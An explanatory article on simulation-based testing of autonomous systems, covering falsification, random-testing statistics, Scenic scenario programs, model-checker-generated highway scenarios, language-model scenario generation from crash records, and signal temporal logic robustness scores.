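# Generating critical test scenarios in simulation: counterexample search, statistical sampling and random testing

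## Why failures are searched for in simulation

Critical scenario generation uses software to find situations in which a machine breaks a stated requirement. The machine may be a driverless car, an aircraft collision-avoidance system, a ship's controls or an automatic insulin pump. The situations are run in a simulator, where a crash uses only computing time. Researchers also use the terms falsification, safety validation and scenario-based testing, which overlap in meaning but are not exact synonyms. Much of the work concerns learning-enabled systems, in which at least one part is a trained model rather than hand-written code. In a car, that part is often perception, the software that turns camera or laser data into a list of nearby objects.

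The alternative to simulation is to drive the car on real roads and count its failures. Motor vehicle crashes in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles in 2013. Kalra and Paddock calculate in *Driving to Safety* that, to show with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse, a developer would need 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about twelve and a half years to cover that distance. A larger fleet would take less time, but the calculation assumes a constant failure rate, so strictly the count starts again whenever the developer changes the software.

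Engineers can stage emergencies on closed test tracks, but the work is slow. In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (Fremont, Kim and colleagues, 2020), setting up one scenario with a dummy pedestrian took about eight people half a day, and around 25 runs took another half day. *Declarative Scenario-based Testing with RoadLogic* (Ničković, 2026) describes exhaustive real-world testing as costly, impractical and dangerous. Simulation avoids these problems but is somewhat less realistic. Popular simulators typically move the surrounding cars by simple rules or replay recorded trajectories, according to *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues, 2026).

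### A pedestrian who hesitates

The scenario that Fremont and colleagues tested on the track began in a simulator, and it illustrates all the parts of the method. A car turns right at an intersection and meets a pedestrian who starts to cross, stops partway and then goes on. The system under test (in driving, the ego vehicle) was a car running Apollo 3.5, an open-source driving package from the Chinese company Baidu. Everything else belongs to the environment. The researchers fixed most of it, including the starting positions and the pedestrian's walking speed of 1 metre per second, and left three parameters open, each uniformly distributed over its range: a delay of 7 to 15 seconds before the pedestrian sets off, a walk of 4 to 7 metres before the hesitation, and a hesitation of 1 to 3 seconds. Here, "abstract scenario" means a family of situations like this, with some parameters left open.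 Fixing all three gives a concrete scenario, which is ready to run. Ničković, however, describes a four-level scheme from PEGASUS, a research project on testing automated cars: functional, abstract, logical and concrete. In that scheme, a family with open parameter ranges is a logical scenario, and "abstract" names a separate, higher level.

The requirement was that the distance between the centre of the car and the centre of the pedestrian stay above 2.5 metres throughout.

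In one concrete scenario from the study, the pedestrian waits 11.53 seconds, walks 4.24 metres and hesitates for 2.93 seconds. At each step, the simulator feeds Apollo artificial sensor data, Apollo steers and brakes, and the simulator moves the car and the pedestrian accordingly. The output is a trace, a record of where everything was at each moment. A monitoring program reads the trace, finds a smallest distance of 1.91 metres and returns a verdict of fail. Another scenario, with a wait of 8.50 seconds, a walk of 4.23 metres and a hesitation of 2.13 seconds, passed with a smallest distance of 4.05 metres. VerifAI, the open-source toolkit that ran the tests, stores the parameters and the verdict, then picks another concrete scenario to run. It can pick at random or use the margins by which earlier runs passed or failed (their robustness) to guide the choice.

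A concrete scenario that ends in a violation is a counterexample, and the search for one is called falsification. Fremont and colleagues ran 1,294 tests, all drawn from uniform distributions without steering the search toward failures. Of these, 2% violated the requirement, which gives roughly 26 counterexamples. They called the search crucial because their plots showed no simple relation between the parameters and the near-collisions that a few hand-picked tests could have revealed. This is a reasonable argument against relying on hand-picked tests, but it isn't evidence for or against steered search, which they did not try in this experiment.

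The 2% is a share of the parameter space the researchers chose, not an estimate of how often such a car endangers a pedestrian. Widening the range of delays to include pedestrians who set off long after the car has gone would lower the share without any change to the car.

### Exact meanings without a proof

The word "formal" in that study's title refers to the scenario family and the requirement, which are both defined exactly. Fremont and colleagues wrote the scenario family as a program in Scenic, a programming language for describing environments, and the program defines which concrete scenarios belong to the family and how probable each one is. They wrote the requirement in a temporal logic, a notation for statements about how quantities behave over time. Any trace then either satisfies the formula or violates it, whereas a requirement such as "the car should be considerate towards pedestrians"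 would depend on an observer's judgment.

A requirement can be stated exactly and still be slightly wrong. The test car's front bumper was 2.1 metres from its centre, but its sides were only 0.95 metres from it. A pedestrian standing 2.4 metres from the centre is therefore 0.3 metres from the car when directly in front of it and 1.45 metres away when directly beside it. Both positions violate the formula, but Fremont and colleagues acknowledge that a violation from the side is not always a near-collision.

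Deshmukh and Sankaranarayanan's *Formal Techniques for Verification and Testing of Cyber-Physical Systems* defines verification of a cyber-physical system, a machine in which software and physical parts interact, as proving that it meets its requirement for every initial state and every allowed input. Falsification means finding one initial state and one input for which it does not. In practice both are best-effort searches, and either can end without a result, which leaves open whether the system meets the requirement. One counterexample is enough to show that the simulated system has a fault, but even a thousand passing tests in a row do not show that it has none.

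A single finite simulation run can refute only some requirements. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, distinguish safety properties (a bad event never happens) from liveness properties (a good event eventually happens). A finite run can refute "the car never hits anyone" but not "the car eventually arrives", since the car might still arrive later. If the second requirement is given a deadline, such as "the car arrives within 100 seconds", a finite run can refute it too.

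Whether this counts as a formal method is partly a matter of taste. *Algorithms for Validation*, the textbook by Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues, puts falsification under sampling-based analysis and treats formal methods separately, beginning with reachability analysis, which computes all the states a system could reach. Fremont and colleagues use the word "formal" more broadly. Their approach tests a system against a formal specification, but its conclusions are no stronger than those of any other testing.

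### Three tasks

Finding a counterexample is only one thing a developer might want. Corso and colleagues write x for everything the environment does to the system during a run, f(x) for the resulting trace, and ψ for the requirement. They hold the system and the rest of the environment fixed, so that x alone determines the outcome. They then define three tasks:

- Falsification: find any x for which f(x) violates ψ.
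- Most-likely failure analysis: among all x for which f(x) violates ψ, find the one with the highest probability density p(x).
- Failure probability estimation: compute the chance that f(x) violates ψ when x is drawn from the distribution p(x).

Falsification needs no probabilities, which makes it convenient for debugging, but the counterexample it finds may be very unlikely. If a car fails only when a pedestrian stops, turns round twice and lies down, that fault is probably not the one to fix first. Searching for the likeliest failure addresses this problem, but it requires a believable p(x) from data or expert knowledge. In the pedestrian example p(x) is flat, so every counterexample is equally likely and no single failure is the likeliest. If the researchers had, for example, measured real hesitations and found most of them short, counterexamples with short hesitations would be likelier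 than those with long ones.

Estimating the failure probability is the task that matters for certification, because many machines cannot be designed never to fail, and the regulator has to ask how often they will. A counterexample helps little with that estimate. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) observes that falsification methods usually cover a limited portion of the failure space. The three-way division is still used, and *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) adopts it for ships.

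In the pedestrian example, x is unusually small because it has only three numbers. In most of the work that Corso and colleagues survey, x is a sequence of disturbances, such as a gust of wind or a sensor error at each time step, and the number of possible sequences grows exponentially with the length of the run.

### Treating the system as a black box

The tester can perform all three tasks without looking inside the system, by supplying an environment, running the simulation and reading the trace. Corso and colleagues call a system a black box if its internal model is unknown or too complex to reason about explicitly. A car driven by neural networks is usually a black box in the second sense, because its developers know every weight but cannot work out from the weights how the car will behave.

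Some tools can prove properties of a neural network by analysing its weights. Corso and colleagues judged in 2020 that these tools worked for small networks, but that networks with millions or billions of parameters were generally too large for them. Deshmukh and Sankaranarayanan report the same divide within a single vehicle, where verification had early successes with the small networks that control motion but made less progress with the large networks used for perception.

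Perception is also hard to prove correct because nobody knows how to write the requirement. A proof about a pedestrian detector would need an exact statement of which arrays of pixels contain a pedestrian. Testing the whole car in simulation avoids this problem because the simulator records the pedestrian's position, so the requirement can be stated as a distance in metres between the car and the pedestrian. That distance depends on the pedestrian as well as the car, so a proof would have to cover the networks, the rest of the software, the physics and the other road users together.

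Black-box testing also lets a third party examine a product when the company that makes it does not want outsiders to see how it works. According to a Stanford AI Lab summary of this research, testers using this approach give up formal guarantees in exchange for scale.

### What random testing costs

The simplest black-box method is uniform random testing, which draws each test uniformly from the allowed parameter ranges, independently of earlier results. Any more elaborate search has to outperform it. Its performance depends only on the failure probability, p.

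If each test independently fails with probability p, the chance that n tests all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of finding at least one failure is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Finding the first failure takes 1/p tests on average.

| Failure probability p | Average tests to first failure | Chance of a failure within 1,000 tests | Tests for a 95% chance of a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | almost 100% | 29 |
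| 0.001 | 1,000 | 63% | 2,995 |
| 0.000001 | 1,000,000 | 0.1% | about 3 million |

Suppose a simulation takes thirty seconds and the tester has one computer. The average wait for a counterexample is then five minutes for p = 0.1, a little over eight hours for p = 0.001, and nearly a year for p = 0.000001. At the 2% rate of the pedestrian scenario, finding one takes an average of 50 tests, or 25 minutes, so a cleverer method seems unnecessary if one counterexample is enough. The formula does not include the number of parameters, so a scenario with two hundred parameters is no harder for random testing than one with three if the same share of tests fails. Random testing becomes impractical when failures are rare, and in a mature system late in development they can be extremely rare.

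When every test passes, the same formula gives an upper bound on the failure probability p. The 95% bound is the value of p at which n straight passes would have only a 5% chance of happening, that is, (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. For small p the solution is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this rule to surgeons for any n above 30. By this rule, a surgeon with no deaths in 100 operations cannot rule out a death rate of 3%. Similarly, 30 clean test runs bound p at about 0.1, 3,000 bound it at 0.001, and 3 million bound it at one in a million. The same calculation gives Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles, which is 3 divided by 1.09 per 100 million miles.

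Corso and colleagues use Hoeffding's inequality, a general result, to derive a different bound on p when no failures occur. The bound is valid but very loose when p is small. Showing with 95% confidence that p is at most 0.001 would take about 1.8 million tests without a failure, compared with 3,000 by the direct calculation.

Estimating the failure probability p takes more tests than bounding it. Kalra and Paddock calculate that an estimate within 20% of the true value, at 95% confidence, requires about 96 observed failures. Observing that many takes about 96,000 random tests if p is one in a thousand, and about 96 million if it is one in a million.

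The 3/n bound requires the tests to be independent draws from the distribution of interest. An active sampler breaks this condition because it uses earlier results to choose the next scenario, so 3,000 guided tests without a failure do not justify the claim that p is below 0.001. Corso and colleagues say that testers may deem a system safe when "adequate exploration" finds no failure, but that judgment depends heavily on what counts as adequate. The Stanford AI Lab lists as an open problem how confident anyone can be that a system is safe after a search finds no failures. Importance sampling partly addresses this problem by deliberately oversampling failures and then correcting the count.

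## Describing the space of possible scenarios

Before software can search for failures, someone has to define the set of scenarios it may search. The pedestrian scenario used three parameters, each with a range of values. These ranges form a box with one dimension per parameter, and each point in the box is a concrete scenario. This works if the tester can set everything that varies before the run begins. It does not directly cover quantities that change during the run, such as the speed of the car ahead, because these have a value at every instant.

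### Signals and control points

The usual remedy is to describe such a signal by a few control points. The tester picks some moments in the run, the sampler chooses a value for each, and a fixed rule fills in the rest, by holding each value until the next control point or by joining the values with straight lines. Suppose the car ahead varies its speed over a 30-second run, with control points 5 seconds apart. That makes seven values, at 0, 5, 10 and so on up to 30 seconds, so the search has seven dimensions. A second signal with the same control points, such as the car's position within its lane, brings the total to fourteen. Each quantity that varies between runs but not during them, such as the brightness of the light, adds one more dimension.

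Adding control points allows more varied behaviours but makes the space much larger. Trying every combination of ten values per dimension takes ten million runs with seven dimensions and a hundred trillion with fourteen. Using too few control points leaves some behaviours out. For example, with straight lines between points five seconds apart, the car ahead cannot brake, release the brake and brake again within three seconds. If only that manoeuvre makes the system crash, no search of this space will find the crash.

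The number of control points also changes how often a given behaviour turns up. Suppose each speed value in a 10-second run holds until the next control point, and the system fails only if the car ahead stays in the lowest fifth of its allowed speed range throughout. Uniform random testing produces this behaviour once in 25 runs (5²) with two control points, but once in about 9.8 million (5¹⁰) with ten, although the system, the fault and the allowed speeds are the same.

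### Scenic programs

Plain ranges are also awkward for scenes with several objects, because the objects constrain one another. Fremont, Dreossi and colleagues (2019), in *Scenic*, give the example of twelve cars on a road. Sampling uniformly from all possible arrangements produces cars that face sideways or backwards, or even overlap. They designed the Scenic language, later used for the pedestrian scenario, to avoid this. They first used it to generate images for testing and retraining a car-detection network, so the early version described only still scenes.

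Running a Scenic program once produces a scene, which is a value for every property of every object. Because the program contains random choices, it defines a probability distribution over scenes. Much of the language concerns spatial relations. For example, a tester can put a car half a metre left of the kerb, or 20 to 40 metres ahead of the ego vehicle and within 5 degrees of the direction of traffic. The half metre is measured from the kerb to the car's right-hand edge, so the position of the car's centre depends on its width, which depends on the car model, which may be random. Scenic works out the order in which to compute these values.

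The tester can narrow the distribution with `require` statements, which are either hard constraints that must hold in every scene or soft constraints that must hold with at least a stated probability. Default hard constraints require objects to lie inside the workspace, not overlap and be visible from the ego vehicle, though the tester can switch off the visibility constraint. Scenic discards every draw that breaks a hard constraint and rescales the probabilities of the rest. If x is uniform between 0 and 1, adding `require x > 0.5` makes it uniform between 0.5 and 1.

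Testing a whole vehicle also requires movement. The extended *Scenic* (Fremont et al., 2020) adds behaviours, small programs that choose an object's actions while the simulation runs and can react to other objects. A Scenic program then outputs a scene and a policy, a rule that chooses each agent's next actions based on everything that has happened so far. Scenic contains no physics, so the simulator computes the effects of these actions, including each agent's trajectory. The same program can run in more than one simulator.

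### A car that cuts in

The program below adapts a pattern from *A Customizable Dynamic Scenario Modeling and Data Generation Platform for Autonomous Driving* (2020), in which a badly parked car pulls out in front of the ego vehicle. Here, a slower car ahead in the next lane to the left moves into the ego vehicle's lane as the ego vehicle approaches. The map is a one-way, three-lane highway.

```
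 1  param map = localPath('highway.xodr')
 2  model scenic.domains.driving.model
 3
 4  SPEED = Range(3, 8)
 5  TRIGGER = Range(8, 20)
 6
 7  behavior CutIn(newLane):
 8      do FollowLaneBehavior(target_speed=SPEED) until (distance from self to ego) < TRIGGER
 9      do FollowLaneBehavior(target_speed=SPEED, laneToFollow=newLane)
10
11  lane = Uniform(*network.lanes)
12  ego = new Car on lane.centerline, with speed 10
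13  spot = new OrientedPoint following roadDirection from ego for Range(25, 40)
14  other = new Car left of spot by 2.5, with speed SPEED, with behavior CutIn(lane)
15
16  require eventually other in lane
17  terminate after 20 seconds
```

Lines 4 and 5 leave open the other car's speed, in metres per second, and the distance, in metres, at which it reacts. The behaviour in lines 7 to 9 keeps the car in its own lane until the ego vehicle is closer than that distance, then makes it steer across to follow the ego vehicle's lane. Lines 11 and 12 pick a lane and put the ego vehicle at a random point on its centre line. The program gives the ego vehicle no behaviour because the system under test drives it. Line 13 marks a spot 25 to 40 metres further along the road, and line 14 puts the other car to the left of that spot, with its nearer side 2.5 metres away. If the car is 2 metres wide and the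 lanes are 3.5 metres wide, it sits in the middle of the next lane. Line 16 keeps only runs in which the other car completes the move. The program leaves five things open: the lane, the starting point, the gap, the speed and the trigger distance.

Suppose the first draw puts the ego vehicle in the leftmost lane. The other car would then be off the road, so Scenic rejects the draw and tries again. The second draw picks the middle lane, a gap of 31 metres, a speed of 4.2 metres per second and a trigger distance of 12.5 metres. This starting scene satisfies every constraint, so Scenic passes it to the simulator. At each time step, Scenic runs the behaviour and sends the chosen actions to the simulator, which moves everything forward by one step. Scenic then reads back the new positions. With CARLA, a widely used open-source driving simulator, the default step is 0.1 seconds.

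If the ego vehicle stays at 10 metres per second, it closes on the other car at 5.8 metres per second. After 3.3 seconds, the centres of the two cars are less than 12.5 metres apart, and the other car starts to cross. If both cars are 4.5 metres long, their bumpers are then about 7.4 metres apart lengthwise, and that gap will close in 1.3 seconds unless the ego vehicle brakes. The simulation continues, and the finished trace goes to the monitor.

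Because the trigger is a distance, the other car reacts to the ego vehicle. If it instead followed speed and steering curves set by control points, it would change lanes at the same moment whatever the ego vehicle did. With a cautious ego vehicle, the lane change might happen 50 metres ahead, where it tests very little. However, if the ego vehicle never comes within the trigger distance, the reactive car never changes lanes, and line 16 makes Scenic discard the run. Any failure rate then covers only runs in which the cut-in happened, and the system under test partly determines which runs those are.

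### When constraints are tight

Scenic uses rejection sampling, drawing repeatedly until a draw satisfies every constraint. The average number of draws needed is the reciprocal of the share that succeed. About two thirds of draws from the cut-in program have a usable starting scene, so the average is about 1.5.

The problem is much worse if the tester places objects independently and then requires a precise arrangement. Suppose two cars each start at a uniformly random point on a straight, single-lane road 1 kilometre long, and a constraint fixes how far the second car's centre must be ahead of the first's.

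| Required gap | Share of draws that pass | Average draws needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 to 20 metres | 0.99% | 102 |
| 10 to 12 metres | 0.20% | 506 |
| 10 to 10.2 metres | 0.02% | about 5,050 |
| exactly 10 metres | 0% | never finishes |

If the tester instead writes the gap as a spatial relation, placing the second car 10 to 12 metres ahead of the first, nearly every draw passes. When there are three independent constraints and a tenth of draws satisfy each one, only one draw in a thousand satisfies all three.

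Fremont and colleagues found that all the reasonable scenarios they tried needed at most several hundred draws, which took a few seconds. Scenic also prunes the space before it samples, removing positions that cannot satisfy the scenario's constraints. For example, a car that has to fit on the road cannot have its centre at the edge, and a car that must reach a junction within 10 seconds at no more than 15 metres per second must start within 150 metres of it. Pruning removes only draws that would have failed anyway, so it leaves the distribution unchanged, and it could cut the number of draws by a factor of three or more.

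Those figures are for constraints on the starting scene. A constraint on what happens during the run takes far longer to satisfy, because Scenic has to simulate the run before it can reject it. If one run in 500 satisfies the constraint and each takes 30 seconds, finding a usable run takes over four hours on average. Scenic can stop early when a run breaks a `require always` condition, but a `require eventually` condition can fail only at the end.

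### Enumerating situations with a model checker

A Scenic program usually describes one kind of event, which a person has to think of first. The VIVAS framework generates the kinds of event as well. *System-level simulation-based verification of Autonomous Driving Systems with the VIVAS framework* (Goyal, Griggio and Tonetta, 2025) applies it to highway driving in CARLA.

VIVAS starts from a deliberately crude model of traffic with three lanes, an ego vehicle that stays in the middle one, and two other cars. Time advances in one-second steps, and at each step the other cars may accelerate, brake or change lanes, within physical limits and without hitting anything. A 20-second run therefore has 40 control points, one acceleration per car per second, before counting lane changes. VIVAS passes the model to nuXmv instead of sampling from this space. nuXmv is a model checker, a program that uses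 logical reasoning to determine whether a model can ever behave in a given way.

Goyal and colleagues specified the behaviours they wanted using a three-by-three grid of road cells centred on the ego vehicle. An abstract scenario is two successive arrangements of two other cars in this grid. For example, one car is first ahead on the left while the other is alongside on the right, and later both are directly ahead. Each car can be in any of eight free cells at each of two moments, which gives 8⁴ = 4,096 abstract scenarios. They selected 144 of these, partly by leaving out symmetrical ones. For each selected scenario, VIVAS gives the model checker the claim that the sequence can never happen. If the claim is false, the model checker returns a trace in which the sequence happens, and VIVAS turns that trace into driving instructions for the two cars. The model checker found traces for all 144,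 although two took longer than the original limit of 1,000 seconds.

The 144 scenarios were fully covered in the crude model, but they might not all occur in CARLA, which has its own physics and where the real driving software replaces the simple ego vehicle. Goyal and colleagues ran each abstract scenario in four kinds of weather and with three starting positions for the other cars, for a total of 1,728 runs for each of four AI driving systems from CARLA's public competition. A monitor checked whether the planned sequence took place in each run, whether the ego vehicle hit a car in front and whether it reached its destination.

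| Driving system | Abstract scenarios reproduced at least once (of 144) | Runs that followed the plan (of 1,728) | Runs with a crash | Runs with a crash that followed the plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interfuser | 90 | 816 | 253 | 81 |
| TF++ WP Ensemble | 86 | 610 | 228 | 85 |
| TCP | 64 | 235 | 19 | 1 |
| LAV | 35 | 231 | 222 | 18 |

Even with Interfuser, more than half the runs departed from the plan. One reason was that the other cars drove preset distances and did not react to the ego vehicle. The ego vehicle's speed drifted by up to 1 metre per second, so the other cars often ended up in the wrong cell. Measuring the distances relative to the ego vehicle could in principle have fixed this, but the tool that controlled the other cars lacked the commands for it. Another reason was that cars in CARLA could accelerate at up to 12 metres per second squared, while the crude model allowed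 at most 5.6.

About two thirds of Interfuser's crashes happened in runs that departed from the plan. VIVAS still reports these crashes but does not count the runs towards coverage. TCP crashed least, mainly because it stopped whenever a car approached in the next lane. It failed to reach its destination in 1,020 runs.

Coverage of the grid is also a poor measure of how thoroughly the details inside each scenario have been tested. Goyal and colleagues describe a scenario in which Interfuser crashed on a rainy night but not in the other three kinds of weather. A tester who had run it only at noon would have counted it as covered and missed the crash.

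### Crash records and language models

Language models can now write some scenario descriptions, and Scenic is one of the languages they write in. *Generative AI for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Song, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 91 studies and found that most of the work concerned creating, altering or interpreting scenarios. One common weakness was poor performance on cases under-represented in the training data, which is a problem because testers often want rare cases. *David vs. Goliath* (2025) compares language models of different sizes at writing automotive scenarios.

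Crash records can supply rare cases that a language model might not generate on its own. In *ScenicRules*, Chang, Beyazit and colleagues (2026) used reports of autonomous-vehicle collisions published by California's Department of Motor Vehicles. They summarised each report in a paragraph and gave the summary to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, along with an outline of Scenic's syntax and a few examples. The model took about 30 seconds per program and produced 27 near-accident programs. They describe checking the programs by hand and finding that they typically needed only minor refinement. Such a check can catch a missing car or a wrong lane, but it doesn't measure how closely a program matches the crash.

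For ordinary traffic, Chang and colleagues used a conventional program generator. With up to three other road users, it can produce over a million combinations of manoeuvres and positions, so they had to select a subset. The version with two other cars and a pedestrian had 3,232 feasible combinations, each described by seven attributes. They picked 100 so that every other combination differs from at least one of them in at most two attributes. This is good evidence of variety, but only in the attributes the generator has.

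Parashar and Fan (2026), in *Scenario Generation for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems Using Real-World Failure Records*, report a more explicit check. They grouped crash records from the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, into 20 clusters by road type, vehicle movements, the presence of roadworks and the wording of the report, then had OpenAI's GPT 5.2 write one scenario per cluster for the MetaDrive simulator. Seventeen of the 20 scenarios matched their cluster's template completely. In two of the others, the second vehicle moved in the wrong direction, and the remaining one had roadworks that should not have been there.

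I would be wary of reading this as 85% fidelity to real crashes.

The template records only the road type, the two movements and whether there were roadworks. Parashar and Fan also had the language model substitute plausible alternatives for incidents that the simulator could not recreate. For one cluster, whose records contained nothing useful about the crash, the model invented one. Some of the model's crash descriptions contradict their templates. In one, the test vehicle drives straight on, although the template has it turning left.

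### What the space leaves out

Every search result and every failure probability is relative to the space the tester defined. In the cut-in program, the other car's target speed is never below 3 metres per second, so a system that cannot cope with a car that cuts in and stops dead could pass every test, however long the search runs. The choice of simulator can also narrow the space. Parashar and Fan had 1,911 crashes with usable descriptions, but kept only the 235 in which both vehicles were going straight or turning, because MetaDrive could easily reproduce these movements. Tests based on those crashes could not find a fault that appears only when a vehicle reverses.

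The probability of failure depends on the distribution of scenarios as well as the limits of the space. Suppose a system crashes in the cut-in scenario whenever the trigger distance is below 11 metres. If the distance is uniformly distributed between 8 and 20 metres, the system crashes in 25% of runs. If close cut-ins are rarer, and the probability density rises linearly from zero at 8 metres to its maximum at 20, it crashes in about 6%. The counterexamples are the same under both distributions, so the choice of distribution matters much less for falsification. Crash records do not settle which distribution is right, because they show how often situations occur among crashes rather than on the road.

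The choice of space can change which of two systems looks better. Chang and colleagues tested a rule-based planner and one trained by reinforcement learning, and counted the runs that broke at least one of their driving rules. In ordinary traffic without pedestrians or cyclists, the rule-based planner broke a rule in 76.6% of runs and the trained one in 96.9%. In near-accident scenarios, also without them, the order reversed, and the rule-based planner broke a rule in 99.3% of runs and the trained one in 96.5%. These percentages are not crash probabilities, because the rules cover passenger comfort as well as collisions and the sampler used earlier results to choose later tests.

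## Turning a requirement into a score

When a simulation ends, the monitor judges the trace. A pass-or-fail verdict is enough to recognise a counterexample but doesn't indicate where to look for one. Most falsification tools therefore compute robustness, a number that is positive if the trace satisfies the requirement and negative if it violates it. The number's size measures the margin. For the pedestrian requirement, the obvious choice is the smallest distance minus 2.5 metres. A requirement like "whenever the gearbox shifts into first gear, it stays there for 2.5 seconds" has no such obvious score. Signal temporal logic (STL) provides a scoring rule for each part of a requirement, so the formula determines the score.

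### The grammar and the scoring rules

STL is a temporal logic for real-valued signals, such as speed or distance, over bounded stretches of time. Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak (2026), in *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems*, build every formula φ from five forms, separated here by vertical bars:

```
φ ::= true | μ | ¬φ | φ₁ ∧ φ₂ | φ₁ U[a,b] φ₂
```

Here μ stands for an atom, a basic claim about the signals at one moment. It has the form h(x(t)) ≥ 0, where x(t) is the list of signal values at time t and h turns that list into a number. For "speed is at most 120", h is 120 − speed. The symbol ¬ means "not" and ∧ means "and". U means "until", and the numbers a and b set a time window in seconds, counted from the current moment.

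The other operators are abbreviations. "φ₁ or φ₂", written φ₁ ∨ φ₂, means that φ₁ and φ₂ are not both false. "If φ₁ then φ₂" means ¬φ₁ ∨ φ₂. "Eventually φ", written F[a,b] φ, is short for true U[a,b] φ. "Always φ", written G[a,b] φ, means that ¬φ never holds in the window.

The robustness ρ(φ, t) of a formula at time t follows from the robustness of its parts.

| Formula | When it holds at time t | Robustness at time t |
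|---|---|---|
| true | in every case | ∞ |
| μ | h(x(t)) ≥ 0 | h(x(t)) |
| ¬φ | φ does not hold | −ρ(φ, t) |
| φ₁ ∧ φ₂ | both parts hold | the smaller of the two parts' values |
| φ₁ ∨ φ₂ | at least one part holds | the larger of the two parts' values |
| G[a,b] φ | φ holds at every moment from t + a to t + b | the smallest value of φ in that window |
| F[a,b] φ | φ holds at some moment from t + a to t + b | the largest value of φ in that window |
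| φ₁ U[a,b] φ₂ | φ₂ holds at some moment t′ in that window, and φ₁ holds from t to t′ | for each t′, take the smaller of φ₂'s value at t′ and φ₁'s smallest value from t to t′; then take the largest result |

As an example of "until", suppose a car must stay below 5 metres per second until a pedestrian is at least 3 metres away, which must happen within 3 seconds.

| Second | Speed | 5 − speed | Distance | Distance − 3 | Score if the wait ends here |
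|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 3 | 1 | −2 | −2 |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 2.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 4.2 | 0.8 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 6 | −1 | 7 | 4 | −1 |

The largest entry in the last column is 0.8, so the requirement holds with a margin of 0.8. The car speeds up too much at second 3, but by then the pedestrian has been far enough away for one second.

Formulas can be nested to any depth. In *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026), one requirement for five cars in a line is G[0,65] F[0,30] G[0,5] (y₅ − y₄ ≥ 8), where y₄ and y₅ are the positions of two neighbouring cars. At every moment in the first 65 seconds, a five-second stretch with a gap of at least 8 must begin within the next 30 seconds. The monitor scores the formula from the inside out, taking the smallest gap in each five-second stretch, then the largest of those values over 30 seconds, then the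 smallest of those over 65 seconds.

### A speed limit for 20 seconds

A standard test case, AT1, uses a simulated car with an automatic gearbox. The car starts from rest, and its speed must stay at or below 120 for the first 20 seconds, written G[0,20] (speed ≤ 120). By the rules above, the requirement's robustness is the smallest value of 120 − speed in that window, which is 120 minus the peak speed.

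Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues describe the input with seven control points for the throttle, each between 0 and 100, and three for the brake, each between 0 and 325, so the search has ten dimensions. The points are evenly spaced over a 50-second run. In one of their examples, the throttle is fully open at the first three points and closed at the other four, and the brake is not applied. The car's speed peaks at about 119.6 within the window, which gives a robustness of +0.42. In another, the throttle is fully open throughout. The car reaches about 120.2 at the 20-second mark, which gives a robustness of −0.21, so this run is a counterexample.

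A pass/fail monitor gives the near miss the same result as a run in which the car never moves. Robustness distinguishes them, with scores of +0.42 for the near miss and +120 for the stationary car. A search that makes small changes to an input and keeps those that lower the score can therefore progress from gentle driving to full throttle. With only pass or fail, the result stays the same until the search happens to find a violation, and on AT1 even full throttle violates the requirement only narrowly.

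In *Evaluating Optimization Solvers and Robust Semantics for Simulation-Based Falsification*, Lidén Eddeland, Miremadi and Åkesson (2020) ran four search algorithms on AT1, 50 times each, with at most 300 simulations per run. With standard robustness as the score, the algorithms found a counterexample in 52% to 100% of runs. When every pass got the same constant score and every failure got its negative, three of the algorithms never found a counterexample and the fourth found one in 6% of runs.

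The size of the robustness score also matters. Abbas, Fainekos and colleagues (2011) point out in *Probabilistic Temporal Logic Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems*, using a closely related logic, that any trace closer to the original than the original's robustness has the same verdict. For the near miss, any run whose speed differs by less than 0.42 at every moment also passes. This guarantee applies to traces rather than inputs, because a tiny change in the throttle could in principle produce a large change in speed. They also suggest searching for low scores in systems already proved correct, since a low score may reveal a thin safety margin.

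### Flat stretches, kinks and jumps

Robustness reduces a whole trace to one number, and that number usually comes from a single moment. On AT1, the speed at 20 seconds determines the score of both example runs. If straight lines join the control points, the last three throttle points and the last brake point have no effect before that moment. The score is then flat in four of the ten dimensions, so varying only those points gives the search no information.

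Requirements about gears produce a different kind of flatness, because a gear is either engaged or not and so has no margin to measure. Lidén Eddeland and colleagues tested four requirements of the form "after shifting into this gear, stay in it for 2.5 seconds", one for each gear. With the search algorithm CMA-ES, standard robustness found counterexamples in 36%, 78%, 96% and 38% of runs. The pass/fail score gave the same four percentages, which suggests that robustness added no information.

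The minimum and maximum operations also make the score non-smooth. When the critical moment switches from one part of the run to another, the score can turn from falling to rising at a sharp corner, where a method that follows slopes may get stuck. The score can also have several low points, so a search that accepts only improvements may stop at one that is not below zero. These problems come from the system as well as the formula, which is why most tools use search methods that don't need slopes.

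Jumps in the score usually come from the system. Suppose a car's emergency brake engages only if its software predicts a collision. In one run, the car brakes hard and stops 3 metres from a pedestrian. If the pedestrian starts a few centimetres further to the side, the software predicts no collision, the brake stays off, and the car hits the pedestrian. The distance score doesn't indicate that the search is approaching this boundary, because every run on the braking side ends with a comfortable margin.

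### When one signal hides another

Combining signals measured in different units causes the scale problem. For example, one requirement tested in Zhang, Hasuo and Arcaini (2019), *Multi-Armed Bandits for Boolean Connectives in Hybrid System Falsification (Extended Version)*, is that for 30 seconds vehicle speed stays below a set limit, here 135 kilometres per hour, and engine speed stays below 4,780 revolutions per minute (rpm). At 100 kilometres per hour and 3,000 rpm, the margins are 35 and 1,780. Because both conditions must hold, the score is the smaller margin, 35. If the engine speed rises to 4,700 rpm, its margin shrinks to 80 but the score is still 35, so the search cannot tell from the score that the engine is now very close to violating the requirement.

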